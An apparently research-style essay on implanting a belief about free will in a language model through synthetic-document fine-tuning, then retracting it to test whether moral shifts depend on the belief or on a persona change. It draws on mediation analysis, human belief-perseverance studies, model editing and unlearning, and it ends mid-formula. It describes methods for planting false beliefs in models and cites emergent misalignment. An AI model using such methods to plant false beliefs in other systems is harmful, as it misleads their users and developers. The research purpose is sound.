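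The calculation needs three models. The untouched model endorses retribution in 60% of cases and the trained model in 40%. The third has had all the training but has the untouched model's beliefs about free will. If retraction produced exactly this third model and it scored 57%, the indirect effect, through the belief, would be 40 − 57 = −17 points, the direct effect would be 57 − 60 = −3 points, and the total would be −20. The belief would account for 17/20, or 0.85, of the shift, which is also the reversal fraction, R. So with a perfect retraction, R for the moral score measures the share of the shift due to the belief.

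Human studies can't get even the first two scores from the same person because, as *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) points out, no one can both take and not take a treatment. Copying a model solves this problem, but no copy has the training without the belief until the experimenter makes one.

She could try to avoid this by training many models and checking whether those with the strongest belief show the largest moral shift, but something else may drive both. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms* gives the example of apathy, which could influence both what citizens believe about a problem and whether they vote. Likewise, a model may absorb more of the documents' beliefs and tone in some training runs than in others. Imai and colleagues analysed experiments that randomise only the treatment and have a yes-or-no mediator and outcome. They found that, without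 further assumptions, the possible values of the indirect effect always include zero, so one can't tell from the data whether it is positive or negative.

Successfully implanting the belief makes it harder to estimate statistically how much of the moral shift depends on it. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (Han and Lee, 2024) reports simulations in which mediation estimates became unstable when the manipulation worked well and the measure of its success was accurate. A jump in denial of free will from 5% to 85% is a case like this, because the belief score then records little more than which models received the training.

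*Establishing a Causal Chain* (Spencer, Zanna and Fong, 2005) argues that when a proposed process is easy to manipulate, a series of experiments that manipulates it is better than a statistical analysis of measurements alone. This argument supports using retraction. But as Imai and colleagues point out, separate experiments on each link of a causal chain can mislead. Suppose that in half of all models, training raises the belief by 3 units and each unit lowers leniency by 1, while in the other half, training lowers the belief by 1 unit and each unit raises leniency by 3. Both links average +1, yet the effect through the belief is −3 in every model. Following the same model through all three stages avoids this mistake.

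### Why retraction is not a clean intervention

A clean intervention would change the belief and nothing else. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) does this in a model that predicts people's actions in situations such as disasters. The model stores each belief as a separate number between 0 and 1, so the researchers could flip a belief while holding the observations fixed. Flipping beliefs near 0 or 1 changed the predicted actions greatly, while flipping uncertain ones changed them very little. Ordinary language models have no labelled number for belief in free will, and retracting that belief usually means more training, which may change other things too.

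More training can change moral answers directly, without acting through the belief. Imai and colleagues assume that manipulating the mediator (here, the belief) has no such direct effect, and they stress that without this assumption we can learn nothing about the mechanism from the manipulation.

The assumption is doubtful for language models. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to give models one of four habits, such as self-promotion. After this training, the probability Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and a measure of how decisively it preferred some options to others fell from 65 to 33. If retraction uses the same kind of training, it could disturb moral preferences in the same way. Training the adapter on a version of the model from before its assistant training, then adding it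 to the finished model, reduced both kinds of damage by more than half on average.

The experimenter can at least work out how large a side effect would overturn the result. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) recommends this approach for assumptions that experiments can't test directly. Suppose the retraction training raises support for retribution by k points regardless of what the model believes. Then only 17 − k of the 20 lost points returned because the belief changed. A side effect of 7 points would reduce the mediated share from 0.85 to 0.5.

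Retraction can also fail to change the belief itself. *Experimental Causal Chain Designs*, a teaching page, warns that researchers may measure a mediator in one study and manipulate something slightly different in the next, and that the design can't reveal the mismatch. If retraction only teaches the model to answer "yes, people can act otherwise", the belief score will recover while the model goes on using determinism in its reasoning. Support for retribution would then stay at 41%, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute this to the model's character. The indirect tasks and challenges among the belief tests could reveal that the belief is still there.

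*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an approach that avoids retraction training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about ten thousand false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its false fact. When they put an unfamiliar false fact in the tag, the model treated it as its own knowledge on 86% of simple belief questions, compared with 9% for the original model. These beliefs held up less well under challenge than beliefs implanted in the usual way.

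With such a model, an experimenter could replace "nobody could have acted otherwise" in the tag with its denial, without changing the weights. This avoids the side effects of further training, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity about character. If the original sentence also evokes a lenient character, replacing it removes both the belief and the character, so a reversal wouldn't show which one the moral shift depended on.

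### If the belief belongs to the character

Denying free will may be one of the lenient character's opinions. Arguing the model out of that opinion could then make it drop the whole character, including the leniency. Both fractions would be high even though the model had never inferred anything about punishment from determinism.

Truth probes can detect when a model is only reciting a part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin, then tested false claims that those figures would have accepted. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers moved Llama 3.3 70B's internal rating of these claims by only 0.05. The model defended the claims 14% of the time when challenged. If the model in the free-will experiment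 shows a large change on the probe and defends its view, it is probably not just reciting a part.

Deeper changes of character are harder to separate from belief. More intensive character training moved the internal rating by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. Emergent misalignment moved the rating of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. So a model that takes on a character can come to treat some of that character's opinions as true. However, the probes are trained on plain factual statements, and it's unclear what they measure when the statement is about free will.

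A better reply is to choose moral questions on which the belief and the character would lead to different answers. One is whether a woman who pulls a stranger from a river deserves a reward. If nobody could have acted otherwise, she deserves one no more than a murderer deserves to suffer. A model that reasons from determinism should therefore become less willing to say that she deserves a reward, while a warm and lenient character has no reason to. Another is how much to blame a thief who stole because someone threatened his family. People normally blame him less than an ordinary thief. A model that reasons from determinism should see less difference between the two, whereas a merely lenient one could excuse both a little more and still blame the ordinary thief more.

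These questions can add evidence when a result is weak. Suppose persona shifts usually reverse, so the reversal raises the probability of mediation only to 53%. Suppose also that praise falls and then returns after retraction, a pattern with probability 0.7 under mediation and 0.2 under a persona shift. If this evidence is independent of the reversal on punishment, it raises the probability of mediation to 80%.

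The experimenter has to assign each question to an explanation before seeing any answers, as Wu and colleagues did with their behavioural tasks. The rise in "I don't know" answers was fairly specific to the belief "I am incapable". That belief raised the rate by 7 to 16 percentage points in four of their five sets of adapters, while the other pairs of beliefs changed it by at most 3. Many of their other measures were less helpful. Confidence and trust, among others, changed with whether a belief was negative or positive, regardless of which belief it was, and one measure moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. An experimenter should therefore write many more questions than she expects to need.

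She should also report the results question by question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour because two models with the same overall misalignment rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways. Two models that each endorse retribution in 40% of cases could differ just as much in their answers to other moral questions.

### If both explanations are partly right

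Training could give a model both a belief that it reasons from and a more lenient character. Psychologists face the same problem when they test a mediator by blocking it, which means holding it fixed so that it can't respond to the treatment. *Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?* explains that the effect should vanish if it works entirely through the mediator and shrink if it works partly through it. If the belief is almost gone and the moral score has a reversal fraction of 0.5, the belief could account for half of the shift, or every murder case could have reversed and no theft case, a difference that an average would hide.

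Partial retraction at several doses gives a more detailed picture. If the retraction sits in its own adapter, the experimenter can apply it at a quarter, half or three-quarters of its strength, much as Nutter and colleagues varied the strength of theirs. She then plots support for retribution against the belief that remains. With the invented numbers, pure mediation predicts

M = 40 + 20 × (85 − B) / 80

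If the moral shift depends entirely on the belief, support for retribution should be at 50% when denial of free will has fallen halfway, to 45%. If the shift comes entirely from a change in persona, support should stay at 40% at every dose of the retraction adapter. If belief and persona each account for half of the shift, support should be at about 45% at the halfway point and approach 50% as the belief returns to its starting level. The dose has to be varied on the retraction adapter because weakening the original adapter would reduce the belief and the persona change together.

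The relationship between the model's belief in determinism and its moral judgments may not be linear. The model might use determinism in its moral reasoning only when it believes it strongly, so most of the moral recovery would come early in the retraction. That pattern would still be compatible with mediation.

A harder problem is that a larger dose of retraction may also have larger side effects, which could produce the same slope. The order of the changes can help distinguish these side effects from the effect of losing the belief. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved models at intervals while training them to write insecure code. In the runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before any misalignment appeared. If two changes can happen this far apart during training, they may also happen at different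 times during retraction. If the belief disappears in the first tenth of the retraction but support for retribution recovers only near the end, losing the belief is unlikely to be the immediate cause of the recovery.

Wu and colleagues did something close to a partial retraction by subtracting from each adapter the component of its weights specific to one belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained belief's share of choices among beliefs of the same kind (negative or positive) fell from 51% to 45%, where chance is 33%, giving a reversal fraction of about 0.35. Subtracting the component for a different belief left the share at 50%, so the drop wasn't just due to altering the adapter. The free-will experiment would benefit from the same comparison, in which retracting an unrelated belief should leave support for retribution at 40%.

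### If the initial shift is small

R divides by the initial change, so it becomes unreliable when that change is small. Suppose support for retribution falls only from 60% to 56% and then returns to 58%. R is 0.5, but a two-point error in the last score would make it 0 or 1. If the data can't rule out an initial shift of zero, they can't bound R.

The errors are often much larger than two points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. The standard deviation of these scores, 4.4 points, comes from training alone, and asking more questions would not reduce it.

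They give a formula for the number of training runs needed in each group to detect a difference of Δ points nine times out of ten, when σ is the standard deviation between runs:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, as it was across three runs of the Greek test, detecting a 20-point moral shift takes barely more than one run per group, and detecting a 5-point shift takes 17. But moral answers may vary more or less than Greek test scores, and three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 28 points.

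Persona shifts can also vary from run to run. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Emergent misalignment appeared with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. A single run of the retraction test could therefore find or miss a persona shift by chance.

The experimenter should repeat the whole sequence with several seeds and calculate the interval for R by resampling both the runs and the questions. Wu and colleagues did something similar with their adapters. For the largest Gemma model, they found a shift of 23 points, with an interval of 19 to 27 when they resampled only the questionnaire items. The interval widened to 12 to 33 when they also resampled the six adapters.

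Averaging the changes across runs before dividing is also safer, because a single run with a tiny initial shift can produce an enormous R and dominate an average of ratios. The experimenter should report the raw scores next to R, since a return of 17 points out of 20 is much better evidence than 1.7 out of 2. Before training, the experimenter should also decide how large the initial shift must be to justify running the third stage.

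## Can a moral view outlive the belief it came from?

Suppose a retraction works, so the model again answers that people can act otherwise, but its support for retribution stays at 41%. This looks like a persona shift, but the model may instead have concluded from determinism that nobody deserves to suffer, and kept that conclusion after it stopped believing in determinism. People often do this too, and psychologists call it belief perseverance.

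### People who keep a conclusion without its evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told them that they had done well or badly, then later revealed that this feedback had been assigned at random. The participants accepted this, but the feedback still strongly influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. Observers who had watched both the feedback and the debriefing also kept judging the participants by the feedback. The false self-assessments generally disappeared only when the experimenters also explained to the participants that such impressions can persist after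 the evidence for them is discredited.

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) found the same effect with a theory few people care about, so the effect is not limited to people's beliefs about their own abilities, which they may hold unusually stubbornly. Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half of the students, the successful firefighter took risks, and for the other half, he was cautious. In the second of two experiments, the researchers told most of the students that both cases were fictitious. They then asked everyone how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new test items.

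Among students who were not told that the cases were fictitious, the predictions of the two halves were 81 percentage points apart. Debriefing reduced the gap to 36 points, but only to 68 points if the students had first written an explanation of the pattern they saw. The reversal fraction, the share of the change that debriefing undid, was therefore 0.55 without an explanation and 0.16 with one. Each gap compares only two groups of ten students. No group wrote an explanation and skipped the debriefing, so the study cannot show whether explaining had already strengthened the theory before the debriefing.

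People can still believe an explanation after the case that prompted it is discredited. Someone who has reasoned that a good firefighter must sometimes run into a burning building can still believe this after learning that the firefighter who prompted the reasoning never existed. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the belief may be reasonable, because false evidence can draw attention to a real mechanism. But the two groups of students kept opposite theories, so at least one group was wrong.

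### The continued influence of corrected information

Corrected information can also keep affecting people's inferences when they remember the correction, which is called the continued influence effect. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students 13 short reports about a warehouse fire. The fifth report said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later report corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Some students read the correction immediately, as the sixth report, and others read it as the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

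The students then answered ten questions that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who had read an immediate correction gave an average of 4.0 answers that implied carelessly stored materials, compared with 3.5 for those who had read a late correction and 1.3 for the control group. At least 90% of the students in each corrected group recalled the correction.

Johnson and Seifert varied the timing of the correction because a false detail can keep its influence in two ways. A reader may draw conclusions from the cylinders before the correction arrives and then fail to revise them, or she may return to the cylinders later, when a question asks for a cause. Students who read the correction immediately had little time to draw conclusions beforehand, but they relied on the cylinders as much as those who read it later. This suggests that people also use the discredited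 detail to make new inferences. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, report the same pattern in two experiments. In other work, they found that a detail had this influence when it helped to explain the events, but not when the story only mentioned it in passing.

This helps to explain why an alternative explanation works better than a bare correction. If a correction rules out the cylinders without giving another cause for the explosions, the cylinders remain the reader's best explanation. Evidence of arson would give her another one. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* and conclude that people need a coherent alternative to fill the gap a correction leaves. Warning people about the effect is less reliable. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence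 of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning made people rely less on the outdated information but did not stop them from using it.

A retraction that only denies determinism leaves a similar gap, because it doesn't specify what is true instead. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of many possible worlds. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it's unclear where they live instead. Similarly, if it is false that nobody could ever have acted otherwise, perhaps everyone usually could, or only a few people could on rare occasions. The retraction documents should therefore explain how people make choices and what allows them to act otherwise. Like the original documents, they should not discuss what people deserve.

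### Foundations and coherence

Philosophers disagree about whether someone should give up a conclusion after losing the only reason for it. On a foundations theory, every belief needs a justification, so the person must give up the conclusion. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a computer program that works this way. The program stores each belief with its justifications, which can require some beliefs to be present and others to be absent. When a belief loses its last valid justification, the program drops it and rechecks everything that depended on it.

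For the free-will example, such a program might store four beliefs:

- Nobody could have acted otherwise. The justification is the training documents.
- People deserve to suffer only if they could have acted otherwise. The program already accepted this.
- Nobody deserves to suffer. This follows from the two beliefs above.
- The murderer deserves to suffer. This seems obvious, and the program accepts it unless it believes that nobody deserves to suffer.

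If the experimenter discredits the documents, the program drops determinism, then drops the conclusion that nobody deserves to suffer, and restores the belief that the murderer deserves to suffer. This is the full reversal that the retraction test is meant to detect. But if the program also had a second argument that nobody deserves to suffer, such as that nobody chooses the character they act from, it would keep the conclusion. On a foundations theory it should, because the conclusion still has a justification.

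On a coherence theory, a person can keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs, even if they have forgotten why they adopted it. Gilbert Harman defends a version of this view in *Change in View* (1986), where he discusses experiments on belief perseverance. He imagines a student, Karen, who concludes from an aptitude test that she is good at science and music but poor at history and philosophy. She later hears that the report of her results was wrong, but she keeps these beliefs. Harman points out that people rarely keep track of their reasons, so they would lose most of what they believe if they had to give up every belief whose justification they had forgotten. But he also argues that it is incoherent to keep a belief while thinking that all of one's reasons for it relied on falsehoods. Karen should therefore give up her beliefs about her abilities if she realises that the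 false report was her only reason for them.

The AGM theory of belief revision, published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, formalizes the coherence view in logic. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply, with no record of which belief came from which. When new information contradicts the set, the agent gives up only what it must to restore consistency. Hase and colleagues explain that it should prefer to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value.

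An agent believes that nobody could have acted otherwise (D) and that if D is true, nobody deserves to suffer (N), so it believes N. If it then learns that D is false, it can consistently keep N, reject N or suspend judgement, because "if D then N" implies nothing about N once D is false. Under the AGM theory of belief revision, the choice depends on a ranking of how firmly the agent holds its beliefs, so the agent keeps N if N has become firm enough.

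These theories describe how a reasoner should revise its beliefs, whereas the retraction test measures what a model does. A trained model has no list of justifications like the one in Doyle's program. Hase and colleagues also doubt that ordinary training teaches a model to revise its beliefs rationally, because the training text is fixed and predicting the next word doesn't require a model to update related beliefs when a fact changes. But they note that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, which is some evidence that it does. Still, there is no strong reason to expect a model to follow either theory consistently, and it may behave like Doyle's program on some questions and like Karen on others.

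### Stored and recomputed conclusions

Whether a model's moral view survives retraction depends on how the model produces its moral answers. It may derive each answer from its belief in determinism, in which case removing the belief also removes the view. Training may instead have changed the weights so that the model gives the lenient answer without drawing on determinism at all. A conclusion stored this way can survive the loss of the belief.

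It isn't obvious how training would store a conclusion about punishment if the documents never mention punishment. Perhaps a few documents hint at leniency, and the model predicts these passages better once it has accepted determinism. Training could then strengthen the expectation of leniency itself. Further training on the model's own answers would store the conclusion more directly.

A model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so answering alone stores nothing. For Anderson's students, however, writing an explanation seems to have made their theories harder to dislodge. An experimenter could create a stored conclusion on purpose by implanting the belief, copying the model, and training one copy on its own explanations of why the murderer does not deserve to suffer. She would then retract the belief in both copies. If the lenient answers persist only in the copy trained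 on its explanations, she has an example of a stored conclusion to compare with later results.

### How far changes spread in language models

The available experiments on how changes spread concern facts, such as where someone went to university, so their results may not carry over to moral views. Hase and colleagues trained a small model (83 million parameters) on 204 million tokens of statements about people and places. Some facts in this data made others more likely; a person's university, for example, affected their probable occupation. The researchers then edited individual facts and compared the model's answers with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same evidence.

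After the edits, the model gave the new fact 100% of the time. But when an edit should also have changed a dependent fact, the model got that fact right only 1% of the time. In one case, a change of university should have changed a person's most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer did not change accordingly. The training data stated people's occupations directly, so the model had probably memorised them separately and didn't need to infer them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that larger models have logical abilities that theirs lacked.

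*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 models with between 1 billion and 123 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on economics, physics, history and biology. Editing a fact could also change related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited fact concerned a broad concept. Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge, mostly failed to spread beyond its target. Determinism is a very broad belief. If the same asymmetry applies to it, implanting the belief could change the model's views on punishment, and removing it could leave them changed. That would look like a persona shift even if the model's character had stayed the same.

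However, a general failure of belief changes to spread to dependent views can't explain the whole pattern. If implanted beliefs never affected the views that depend on them, training on determinism would not have produced a belief-mediated moral shift. An experimenter who thinks the belief caused the shift therefore has to explain why its effect spread during implanting but not during retraction. One possible explanation is that the model stored the moral view separately from the belief, and another is that the retraction method was too narrow.

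Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, come closer to the retraction test, because they taught models false facts, corrected those facts and measured decisions that relied on them. They trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then had them play a guessing game. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. When asked directly, the eight models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, however, training on false capitals raised the share of false capitals picked by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with matched training on true ones.

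The researchers then corrected one of the models by training it on the true capitals. In the version where false statements had replaced true ones, the corrected model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But it won only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that received the same correction without first learning the false capitals won 88.4%.

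The model had apparently lost the ability to play the game rather than kept a conclusion from its false belief. Only 25 of the 825 games ended with the false capital, and the model's answers were close to random even on questions that had the same answer for either capital. When the original training had presented the false statements alongside the true ones, the model still won 82.7% of games after correction. The experimenter should look at the kinds of answers the model gives, as well as their average, to spot similar damage in the free-will experiment.

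Tian and Rizoiu also studied a case that looks more like a conclusion outliving its source. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, 24 of whom were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. A claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183, so the claim often appeared without the figure that had made it sound convincing.

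But the models had learned the story directly from the wording of the posts rather than inferring it from the figure. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, posts about "arrests for arson" led to the claim in 58.3% of answers, even with the correct count of 24. Posts that mentioned charges instead never led to it, even with the inflated count. Leniency that survives a retraction could likewise come from moral advice left in the free-will documents.

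### Telling a stored conclusion from a persona shift

If the retraction succeeds but the model's support for retribution in ordinary murder cases stays low, the experimenter can try new cases where the model would have to reason from determinism because it is unlikely to have a ready answer. For example, the experimenter could describe an invented polar research station where anyone who lets the water filter clog must eat alone for a month, although everyone agrees that this prevents nothing, and ask whether the offender deserves it.

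In the invented results below, the untouched model endorses punishment in 60% of both kinds of case, and implanting determinism lowers this to 40%.

| What remains after retraction | Murder cases | New cases | Tone and unrelated opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conclusion, because the model recomputed it | 57% | 57% | As before training |
| A stored verdict about murderers | 41% | 57% | As before training |
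| A stored principle that nobody deserves to suffer | 41% | 41% | As before training |
| A lenient character | 41% | 41% | Changed |

A stored verdict about murderers should be fairly easy to recognise, because the model would stay lenient towards them but not towards the person who neglected the filter. A stored general principle is harder to distinguish from a lenient character, since both apply to new cases. The breadth of the change helps more here, because only a change of character should also affect the model's tone and politics. The experimenter should compare the answers that changed after implanting the belief with those that remain changed after retraction. If the change was narrow from the start, a stored conclusion is more likely than a change of character, although a character that differs only in being lenient would produce the same pattern.

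She can also ask the model for its reasons. If it answers that the murderer could not have acted otherwise, it is still using the belief, much as Johnson and Seifert's students kept citing the gas cylinders. If it repeats that nobody deserves to suffer but gives no argument, or a different one each time, this suggests a stored conclusion. If the model has taken on a lenient character, it is more likely to mention compassion, even in answers unrelated to crime. This evidence is not conclusive, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

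Harman's point about Karen suggests a further test. The experimenter tells the model that its view of punishment came from false documents about determinism, then asks about the murderer again. A model that stored the conclusion and has no other reason for it should, if it reasons well, become less confident. A model that is lenient because it has a compassionate character has no reason to change its answer, since its leniency never depended on determinism. But models also tend to give way when a user challenges them, whether or not the challenge is sound. The experimenter should therefore challenge an opinion that the training did not affect in the same way, and count only how much more the answers about punishment change.

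## How can an implanted belief be taken away?

There are at least six ways to take away an implanted belief. The retraction test requires one that removes a metaphysical belief and leaves the other effects of the training in place. Some of them can't do this even in principle, and nobody has yet shown that any of the others can.

### Arguing the model out of it

The easiest method is to contradict the model in conversation. The experimenter argues that people can act otherwise, or shows the model evidence for it, then asks about the murderer in the same conversation. The weights don't change, so the model will deny free will again in any new conversation. The unchanged weights are useful for the test, because any lenient character that training put into them is still there when the model answers. If an argument purely about determinism restores the model's support for retribution, that is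 decent evidence that the model was reasoning from its belief.

But it is often hard to argue a model out of an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by how plausible they were to begin with:

- events dated after the model's original training text ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
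- earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

They first checked how widely the models applied each implanted belief. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. In practical tasks such as writing the oven code, the models often used the implanted fact unless it was egregiously false.

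Then they challenged the beliefs. In one test, they began the prompt with "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, which lowered belief only slightly. When asked to find the error in a passage that repeated the implanted fact, the models usually failed on all but the least plausible facts. They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, debate the trained models and point out contradictions for four turns. The trained models kept most of their beliefs, apart from some of the egregious ones, and often tried to persuade their opponent. One had been trained to believe that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it. It answered each objection with details about rural turnout from its training documents.

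Extra reasoning did not help either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and it changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

Documents were more effective than arguments. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. However, for most types of fact, a search result supporting the false fact moved the untrained model about as far in the other direction. The models seem to defer to authoritative text in the conversation, whichever side it supports. An experimenter could still use a search result to retract determinism, as long as the text contains nothing about blame or punishment. She should also show the same text to the untouched model, which never held the belief, to see how much the text alone changes its answers about punishment.

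It is unclear which of the four types of fact determinism most resembles, but it is probably closer to the plausible ones, because many philosophers have defended it and no simple observation refutes it. This can be checked beforehand by measuring the probability the model gives to determinism. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false answer before they implanted it predicted fairly well how deeply it could be implanted (an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures). If the model already gives determinism a high probability, the implanted belief should be deep and hard to argue away.

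Conversation most easily removes beliefs that the model barely held, and those are the least likely to have changed its moral answers. Slocum and colleagues point out that they tested isolated facts, while a belief about free will is tied to many others.

### Training on the opposite, or on a debunking

Further fine-tuning can make a retraction permanent, and the experimenter has to choose what to argue in the new documents. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a belief. Suppose you believe that a wall is red because it looks red. If the painter tells you that she painted it white, she rebuts your belief by giving you a reason to think it false. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, this undercuts your belief, because the wall's appearance is no longer good evidence of its color, though it may still be red.

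Documents that rebut determinism would describe a world in which people could often have acted otherwise. Documents that undercut it would report that the studies supporting it were fabricated, but leave open whether people have free will.

Undercutting and rebutting should leave a model with different beliefs. Suppose it denied free will in 5% of answers at first and in 85% after implanting. If it revised its beliefs rationally, undercutting should return it to about 5%, its rate before it saw the discredited evidence. Rebutting adds new evidence for free will, so the model might end up more convinced of free will than it ever was, and its support for retribution could then rise above the original 60%. The reversal fraction would be greater than 1 because the experimenter had implanted a second belief, but she might mistake this for an unusually complete recovery.

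So undercutting is the better choice in theory, but it requires the model to connect its belief with the source, and there isn't much evidence that training teaches models to do this. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the belief was equally strong in each case. They also began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened only the egregious beliefs, although the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked.

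In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found a starker form of the same problem. Fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false makes models believe the claim. According to a news report on their work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect survived when the documents repeated the denial many times or presented the claim as fiction. Models trained on denials that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic sprint still expected him to beat an amateur runner easily. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, worked better but still left an average belief rate of 39.9% across six claims.

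A debunking document that repeats "nobody could have acted otherwise" in order to deny it may strengthen the belief it is supposed to remove. The models in these experiments did not hold the false claims beforehand, so it's uncertain how the same documents would affect a model that already held them. It would be safer to write rebutting documents that describe how people choose between real alternatives and never mention the doctrine.

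The wording of a debunking may also matter. In informal experiments, *gabeorosan's Shortform* found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. They believed the document's claims significantly less when a statement of roughly the same length attributed it to a known fiction author or had a credible expert call it false. This conflicts somewhat with the finding that labelling a claim as fiction does not help. Gabeorosan guesses that models respond to the kinds of framing that appeared in their original training text. If so, an undercutting document should look like a real journal retraction or a newspaper story about faked data.

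Slocum and colleagues found one framing that kept a model from forming a belief. They trained the model on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend that the false fact was true, then removed the instruction. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role instead of believing the fact. A retraction could fail in the same way. If the experimenter trains the model on conversations in which it follows an instruction to defend free will, the model may learn to defend free will only when playing that part.

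A researcher can prepare to undercut the belief when she implants it. Invented institutions worked as well as real ones, so every document could trace determinism back to one invented research programme. At the third stage, she trains one copy of the model on news that the programme's data were fake and another on documents that describe free choice. If both copies lose the belief and recover their support for retribution, the recovery is less likely to be due to a quirk of either set of documents. She may need a lot of text, since implanted beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though returning a model to its old view may be easier than giving it a new one.

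Le-Cascarino studied reversal in a project that covers 34 questions. The project tracks how well the model distinguishes between claims while a belief is implanted and while it is removed, and checks whether the two phases are asymmetric. It groups the insertion results by the theme of the claim and the reversal results by the style of framing.

### Training on something else

An experimenter could also try to make the model forget the belief by training it on text that has nothing to do with free will, such as recipes or maths problems, and testing it at intervals until it stops denying free will. This avoids teaching it anything about free will or punishment, but the training may also overwrite other things the model has learned, including a lenient character. If the belief and the moral shift fade together, that is therefore only weak evidence that the shift depended on the belief.

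The method may also be slow. When Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages into the training documents, the implanted beliefs were about as deep as they were without the pages. Training on web pages afterwards might weaken the beliefs more, because the model would no longer be training on the false claim.

Unrelated training may be more useful for testing whether another method worked. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give a model a bad behaviour, suppress it with standard training methods, and then continue training on 6,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. They save copies along the way and test each one to see whether the behaviour has come back.

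A belief removed by unlearning may well return if the model is trained further. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that after unlearning, fine-tuning on loosely related or even seemingly unrelated text can bring the forgotten material back. In one example, a model fine-tuned only on generic facts about Harry Potter, such as his date of birth, again reproduced passages it had supposedly unlearned.

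The experimenter could take a copy of the model after the retraction and train it briefly on general philosophy that doesn't discuss free will. If the copy's denial of free will jumps from 10% back towards 85%, the retraction had only suppressed the belief. Lenient answers about punishment after the retraction would then be poor evidence that the model's character had changed, since the belief was still in the weights and the model may have been using it.

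### Undoing a weight change

If the belief sits in an adapter, the experimenter can delete the adapter. For each matrix of weights W that the adapter modifies, the trained model uses

W = W₀ + BA

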